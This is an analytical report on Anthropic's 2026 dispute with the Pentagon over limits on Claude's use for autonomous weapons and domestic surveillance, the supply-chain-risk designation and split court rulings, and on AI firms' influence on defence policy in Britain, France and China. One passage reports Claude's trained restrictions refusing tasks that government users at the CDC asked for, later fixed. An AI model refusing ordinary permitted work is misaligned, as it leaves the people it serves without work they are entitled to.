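One argument against Anthropic's limits is that a supplier should not rule out an operation the law allows. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a practice or refuse to fund it, but neither can remove Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while reserving control over lawful uses of its product.

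Commanders also need to know in advance what a tool will do. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as giving the company a veto. After a military operation abroad, an Anthropic executive asked another Pentagon supplier about Claude's part in it. News reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but officials began to wonder whether they could rely on Claude the next time.

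The Pentagon also worries that Anthropic's terms could reach it through its contractors. If an arms maker builds Claude into a product, the terms can come with it, and they would remain even if the Pentagon cancelled its own agreement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael made this point on CNBC on November 20, asking who was in his department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He weakened the point by adding that Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for weapons development, which the company allows, according to RedState, an outlet that otherwise welcomed the Pentagon's court victory.

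Anthropic says it never claimed the right to decide. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A manufacturer can decline to sell its product for a use it thinks is unsafe, and the customer can buy from someone else. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

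He wanted the limit on weapons because Anthropic's tests had convinced it that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake can kill the wrong people. He wanted the limit on surveillance because Anthropic thinks Congress and the courts wrote the law for a time when nobody could analyse so much data about so many Americans, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" protects people less than it seems to.

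The argument from accountability shows that the Pentagon should not have to accept a supplier's limits, but not that the government may punish the supplier for insisting on them. Buying from someone else would also have kept the decision with elected leaders. The argument is weaker where Congress has not considered the question, because "all lawful uses" then leaves the decision to the executive branch alone. Anthropic's position was hardest to defend while Claude was the only model on the classified network, because Anthropic could nearly prevent a use by refusing it. By May, the Pentagon had eight suppliers on its list, so this objection was much weaker.

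### From the ultimatum to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its amendment for classified networks the same day.

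The legal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum that Michael finished on March 2, the next working day. Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

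Michael's email is hard to reconcile with his memorandum, in which he had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. He may still have been using the designation as leverage, or he may not have controlled what Hegseth and Trump had already announced. The two sides were apparently close to a contract after the government had punished Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On March 26, Judge Lin blocked the measures before her. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, which left Anthropic excluded as a supplier under one law but not the other. The appeals judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of courts managing how the Pentagon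 gets its AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why the courts could differ

| | Section 3252, from the defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
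| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Designation | Struck down | In force |

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks, and wrote that a supplier that argues openly about its terms does not become a potential adversary by being stubborn. The government's evidence also changed during the case. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, government lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version, although the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully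 inspect.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects, and had denied it a hearing before acting. She blocked the designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The government had admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to impose that ban. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

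Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Neomi Rao joined. His argument rests on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view it deliberately manipulates how the product works, and the risk that it will do so is a "certainty". The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 Act depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

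Katsas also relied on experience, writing that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The refusals Lin examined at the Centers for Disease Control involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix them. They are evidence that a trained restriction can get in an official's way, but weak evidence about what would happen in a military operation.

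The 2018 Act, like Section 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic said ending its contract would have been enough. According to National Law Review, the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system. The majority also doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had climbed above $900 billion since the exclusion.

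Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only similar acts of subversion or deception. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

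Her warning about the consequences is hard to dismiss. National Law Review points out that a software company could also count as a risk if it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or if it sends out updates. The text supports Katsas in one respect, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in the earlier law, and it presumably meant something by the change. But a law that covers every kind of supplier can still be limited to hostile conduct.

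The difference in wording explains why one designation fell and the other stands. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's view that Anthropic was not acting maliciously. But the wording can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, where they drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. The majority concluded that officials cared about the contract term, not the company's opinions. Lin thought it showed that they had never feared Anthropic and wanted to make an example of it. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's reading, because it listed the company's hostility "through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk.

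Neither ruling has settled the matter. On October 13 Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In San Francisco, Lin's permanent injunction remains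 in place, and National Law Review reported no further action there after the September ruling.

### What each route achieved

The contract protected Anthropic's limits only until the Pentagon objected to them. After that, the company could keep Claude out of the disputed uses but could not stop the military from pursuing them with another model. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not do so for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Keeping Claude out of those uses was a real result for a company whose stated worry was what Claude itself might do, but the limits failed as an attempt to set military policy.

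Anthropic gained more through the courts than by any other route, although none of those gains concerned surveillance or weapons. Lin's order protects its business with civilian agencies and its unrelated dealings with defence contractors. Before the order, more than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Even a court victory in Washington would only remove the other designation. No judge has suggested that the Pentagon must buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic never asked for that.

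Congress had a formal role in the designation but did little with it. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss this, and Lin noted that Congress had not asked for more. Senator Slotkin's bill would put both of Anthropic's limits into law, but it has not passed. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would place incident-reporting duties on the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, like Anthropic, but not on the military.

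Going public brought Anthropic some unusual allies. According to its petition, outside groups and individuals filed 15 supporting briefs. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians were among those who wrote them. The opinion lists only one supporter for the government, Thayer. The support from competitors' employees is notable because they had no obvious commercial reason to help. But the briefs can't show what most voters think, since only people who care enough write them, and they did not persuade Katsas or Rao.

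Publicity also had drawbacks for Anthropic. Michael treated the company's statements as a reason to distrust it, and on the day he wrote that a deal was close, The Information published an internal note in which Amodei described the safety measures in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The note can't have caused the designation, which came a day earlier, but it is unlikely to have helped the negotiations. A quiet refusal might have made a deal easier, but without its public statements Anthropic would have had no claim of retaliation to bring before Lin.

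The exclusion did not put investors off for long. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That can be true despite the listing, which mainly shows that most of the company's value does not depend on the Pentagon. But the listing also weakens Anthropic's claim of serious harm, as Katsas's remark about its valuation shows.

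Amodei had lunch at the White House and signed the accord four days after the Washington ruling. This did not help Anthropic with the designation. The government's lawyers opposed a rehearing seven weeks later, and Michael, a vice-chair of the task force that oversees the accord, said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He had earlier called Mythos "a separate national security moment", which suggests that officials feel free to work with Anthropic where they need its technology and exclude it where they don't. Mythos, rather than goodwill from the president, probably kept the company in contact with the government.

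### Whether the limits survive elsewhere

OpenAI's public principles resemble Anthropic's. In July 2026 it said its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the published contract wording on weapons depends on law and Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold regardless of policy.

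The surveillance limit has survived better, in wording that OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their contract a few days after signing it. They were responding to critics whom Anthropic's dispute had alerted, so this is probably Anthropic's largest effect on any Pentagon contract, though a competitor negotiated it. The other suppliers accepted the phrase "lawful operational use", which includes neither limit.

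OpenAI now says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, and that a company's role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Supporting legislation is more modest than imposing a contractual ban and easier to defend on democratic grounds. A law would also bind every supplier. But no statute yet contains either of Anthropic's limits in full.

### Whether the punishment made other companies comply

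The timing suggests that several competitors accepted the Pentagon's position without needing punishment to persuade them. At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted Amodei to give way. But if he was right, those companies had accepted the Pentagon's position before it designated anyone. They may have wanted the contracts or agreed with Hegseth.

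There is better evidence of fear among ordinary contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and worried about similar treatment without any findings or procedure. Thirty-eight people who work on AI at several major companies warned that the measures would discourage debate among those who understand the technology best. Both groups wrote in support of Anthropic, so they had reason to stress the damage. Nobody has yet identified a company that dropped a particular condition because of what happened to Anthropic.

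OpenAI asked for stronger surveillance wording while the government was punishing Anthropic for a similar demand, and it got some. This suggests that the punishment did not simply intimidate other companies. OpenAI may have had more success than Anthropic because it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" and didn't claim a limit that the Pentagon could not change. Companies may have learned to accept the general principle first and negotiate the details afterwards. Testing this would require comparing what the eight suppliers asked for before and after February 27, which the drafts Senator Warren requested might show.

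The September ruling made the threat more serious than it was in spring. Katsas based his finding on how Anthropic trains its model, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the same is true of the models that replaced it. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could designate OpenAI or Google on similar grounds the next time either company refuses something, provided it again shows that there is a security need and that no milder measure is reasonably available.

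Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because businesses and consumers around the world pay for Claude. A start-up that sells mainly to the armed forces might not survive 180 days of removal orders while its lawyers contested the meaning of "manipulate". It therefore has good reason to accept whatever the Pentagon proposes, and outsiders may never learn what limits it would have asked for.

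## Britain, France and China: the same question under other governments

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon made public many of the emails and memoranda behind the US government's decision. No similar documents are known from Britain, France or China. Policymaking in these countries also differs from that in the United States. Neither Britain nor France has a yearly defence policy bill to which lawmakers attach requests on many subjects, and in China the Communist Party decides security policy in private.

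### Britain: two memoranda and a testing institute

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made agreements with two American developers in 2025: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* and the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*.

| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
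| Public services | Better access to government information | Wider use of models by civil servants and small businesses |
| Defence | No mention | "Defence and security" as one possible area for joint work |
| AI Security Institute | Continued research on what models can do and their security risks | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information |
| Legal force | None | None |

The OpenAI memorandum came seven weeks after the government published its Strategic Defence Review, so it can't have influenced the review. It also contains no commitment on defence, which it lists only as a subject that joint work "may include". The best-known result of the Anthropic memorandum is a civilian project. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government's website, and the assistant will begin by helping people find work.

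Anthropic had direct access to British ministers. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), which drew on released documents, reports that the company asked to meet Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Dario Amodei met Kyle on February 10. The documents from the first quarter of 2025 cover energy, the future of AI summits and a new name for the government's AI Safety Institute.

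On February 14 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced the Anthropic memorandum at the same time (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The timing is weak evidence that Amodei asked for the new name, because a department is unlikely to rename and refocus an institute in four days. The Trump administration's dislike of "safety" also gave ministers their own reason for the change. Officials may already have told Amodei what was coming.

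Like CAISI in the United States, the institute tests new models, studies their dangers and depends on developers for early access. When the government renamed the institute, it said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces. Information from a developer could reach defence planners this way, but no published defence policy is known to be based on any of the institute's tests.

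### Tracing the Strategic Defence Review

Three people from outside the Ministry of Defence led the review: Lord Robertson, a former head of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser. ADS Group's *UDSS Members contribute to SDR* reports that the prime minister personally approved them and six experts who supported them. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports a minister's statement that the three reviewers alone decided what went into the text. A company that wanted to change the review therefore had to convince one of them, or someone they trusted.

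Many companies had the chance to try to influence the review. More than 1,700 people and organisations answered the call for evidence, and Robertson told MPs at a hearing that the review had drawn on the views of 200 companies. To test whether a company had influenced the review, a researcher would need its submission and the drafts of the review from before and after that submission.

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) publishes lists of its ministers' meetings with outside organisations. The lists from July 2024, when the review began, to the end of 2025 do not name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Ministers in other departments often met these companies. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 ministerial meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the second half of 2024. Kyle held 15 meetings with Anthropic, OpenAI and five other large technology companies in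 the first three months of 2025, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025).

The defence ministers did meet smaller AI suppliers, and senior defence officials met some of the developers:

| Date | Company | Met with | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 4, 2024 | Mistral | Charles Forte, chief information officer | Not given |
| April 3, 2025 | Palantir | General James Hockenhull | Its work in Ukraine and possible use in British targeting |
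| April 22, 2025 | Scale AI | Maria Eagle, procurement minister | Its work for the ministry, and AI opportunities |
| June 2, 2025 | *Review published* | | |
| June 12, 2025 | Anduril | General Robert Magowan | The review, the AUKUS defence pact and AI |
| July 23, 2025 | Google | Charles Forte | A cloud service for secret data |
| August 16, 2025 | OpenAI | Charles Forte | Not given |
| September 10, 2025 | Palantir | John Healey, defence secretary | A "strategic defence partnership" |

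According to MOD's list for that quarter, Mistral's chief executive met Forte while the reviewers were still working. But Forte ran the ministry's computing and was not one of the three people deciding on the text. The OpenAI meeting, which MOD lists as taking place in Washington, came more than two months too late to affect the text. It could matter for later policy, though the entry doesn't record what they discussed.

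The records are more informative about Palantir, which does not train frontier models. The review called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027, and MOD's list shows that Palantir had briefed Hockenhull on targeting two months before publication. But the briefing came late in the drafting, and British officers had already been studying the same methods in Ukraine for three years. *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (Chatham House, 2025) attributes the review's technology plans to the need to keep up with Britain's adversaries.

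According to The Spectator's *Should the MoD be using AI for our defence strategy?*, the government hired Palantir to design the program that analysed submissions to the review. This gave the company another, less obvious way to affect the review, because a program that sorts thousands of answers can affect which ones a busy reviewer reads first. Nobody has shown that the program favoured any company. A fair test would compare its summaries with the original answers.

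Healey met Palantir in September 2025 to discuss a partnership, according to MOD records, and in December the ministry signed a £240 million contract with the company. Opposition MPs asked whether Peter Mandelson, the dismissed ambassador to Washington, had helped, because his former consultancy had worked for Palantir. The government told the Commons that Mandelson had "no influence on the decision", according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Even if that is right, the September meeting is good evidence that Palantir could reach the defence secretary without him. But the ministry was already a customer and may have wanted the contract as much as Palantir did.

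### France: Mistral in defence and in Brussels

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the Paris company that trains France's best-known AI models. The agreement lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure, under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so the announcement does not show how much the forces will buy. It is also not publicly known whether Mistral must advise on strategy, as the four American companies must under their Pentagon agreements.

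The ministry published an AI strategy in 2019 and set up its AI agency in 2024. Mistral was founded in April 2023, and French governments had wanted national control of sensitive military technology for decades before that. It therefore looks as though the government was already seeking such a supplier and found one in Mistral. Mistral may have negotiated better terms, but only drafts of the agreement could show that.

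Mistral's best-known political connection is Cédric O, who was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. He became an adviser to the company and a shareholder in 2023. French media reported that he had paid €176 for shares that were worth about €23 million on paper by the end of that year. France's ethics authority had barred him for three years from lobbying his former government colleagues. In September 2023, however, the government appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to a committee to advise it on generative AI.

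O's clearest political work was on the EU AI Act. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the European Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Mistral argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models mostly unregulated. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of binding rules. The final text kept binding rules but reserved the strictest for the most powerful models and exempted open models from some duties.

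Mistral probably strengthened France's position. It had good access to the government, and France asked for much the same thing after Mistral did. But Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to protect, and the large American companies also wanted lighter rules. France had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative, and some members of the European Parliament felt misled when the company announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024.

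This success doesn't count as influence on defence, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The European Commission's first proposal already excluded them in April 2021, two years before Mistral was founded.

President Emmanuel Macron openly supported Mistral. Days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, he complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. In February 2025 he urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Macron is head of the armed forces, so his opinion could matter a great deal at the ministry. But no public document shows that he intervened in the military agreement, and officials who wanted a French supplier had few other options.

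### China: the leaders call the meeting

On February 17, 2025, Xi Jinping called the heads of China's leading private companies to a meeting in Beijing. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and five other executives spoke, and then Xi told them what the party expected of private business. Jack Ma of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, were in the audience. State media reported Xi's remarks at length but gave few details of what the executives said, so outsiders cannot compare their requests with later decisions.

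An earlier meeting looks more like consultation. On January 20 Premier Li Qiang asked Liang and other guests to comment on the draft of the government's yearly work report. In the final version, issued in March, the government promised to support the wide use of large AI models. Liang may have encouraged this, but the government had already launched "AI Plus", a programme to promote AI across the economy, in the previous year's report. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the meeting, and the worldwide attention R1 received would have impressed officials even if Liang had not attended.

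Neither meeting is known to have dealt with military strategy, which is the responsibility of the party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, a university professor, Zheng Nanning, gave the lecture. Companies may still reach the leadership through such experts, as they can in Washington.

Procurement notices are the best public evidence of what Chinese companies do for the military. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown's CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. About three-quarters of these were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership, although state-owned arms makers and universities were among the leading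 winners.

The study shows that private companies help carry out China's military AI plans. It can't show whether they helped make the plans, because award notices appear at the end of the process. A supplier may have suggested the project to an officer a year earlier. Public notices also probably omit the most sensitive contracts.

DeepSeek's name in a military tender is even weaker evidence of contact with the company, because an army unit, like anyone else, can download and use its models without speaking to Liang. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from military bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek. An American official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but did not publish evidence that outsiders could check.

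Chinese companies do seem to influence civilian rules. In April 2023 the internet regulator published a strict draft on generative AI, which would have required generated content to be "true and accurate". After comments from companies and scholars, the July version instead asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and products not offered to the public. The government's economic worries also favored looser rules, so the changes can't be attributed to the companies alone.

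Nvidia's H200 chips are a better test of companies' influence on security policy, because the companies and the party wanted different things. Large Chinese developers were eager to buy the chips but could not get them until the party allowed it in August 2026. Pressure from the developers or a shortage of Chinese chips could explain why the party changed its position, but no dated request from the developers or internal decision is public.

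### What each government publishes

| Record | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' meetings with companies | Quarterly lists with a short purpose | No comparable list | Selected meetings, in state media |
| Lobbying by a company's own staff | No register | Yearly reports with subjects, a spending range and the type of official | No register |
| Political advisers' meetings with companies | No list | Only as a type of official in a company's report | No list |
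| Military contracts | Public notices, with security exceptions | Public notices, with security exceptions | Some public notices |

British lists of ministers' meetings give the names and dates that American lobbying reports leave out, but no spending figures. They also appear late. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its list for January to March 2026 in July, and by then a company may already have what it wanted. Many entries give the purpose only as "meeting" or "industry engagement". Ministers have sometimes left meetings off the lists because they considered them private or political, according to mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023).

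The largest gap in disclosure concerns political advisers, who, unlike ministers and senior civil servants, do not have to declare meetings with company executives. The MOD's list of advisers' meetings covers those with senior media figures. Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, held 16 undisclosed meetings with executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta between October 2024 and October 2025. The Guardian needed four requests and 12 months to find this out, according to its article *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*, carried by Hiru News.

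Chandra's meetings overlapped with the defence review. The reported subjects were AI, data centres, regulation and Trump, not defence, but the released minutes were partly redacted. The requests also covered only those six companies, so the minutes can't show whether he met OpenAI or Anthropic. The defence ministers' empty lists are therefore good evidence that they held no declared meetings with the developers, but much weaker evidence that nobody in Downing Street heard from the developers about defence.

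France's register has a different weakness. It covers only contacts that a lobbyist starts, so Mistral does not have to report a call from a minister to Mensch. This matters for a company that the government is keen to help. The European Commission publishes its commissioners' and senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. This difference is one reason campaigners could reconstruct much of the fight over the AI Act but little of Mistral's dealings with the French armed forces. The December 2024 meeting with Forte is public only because Forte was a British official.

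China's open-government rules apply to state agencies but not to party bodies, which make the main decisions on security. If Huawei or DeepSeek persuaded the Central Military Commission to drop a plan, the public would probably never hear of it, so the lack of known examples is poor evidence that this doesn't happen.
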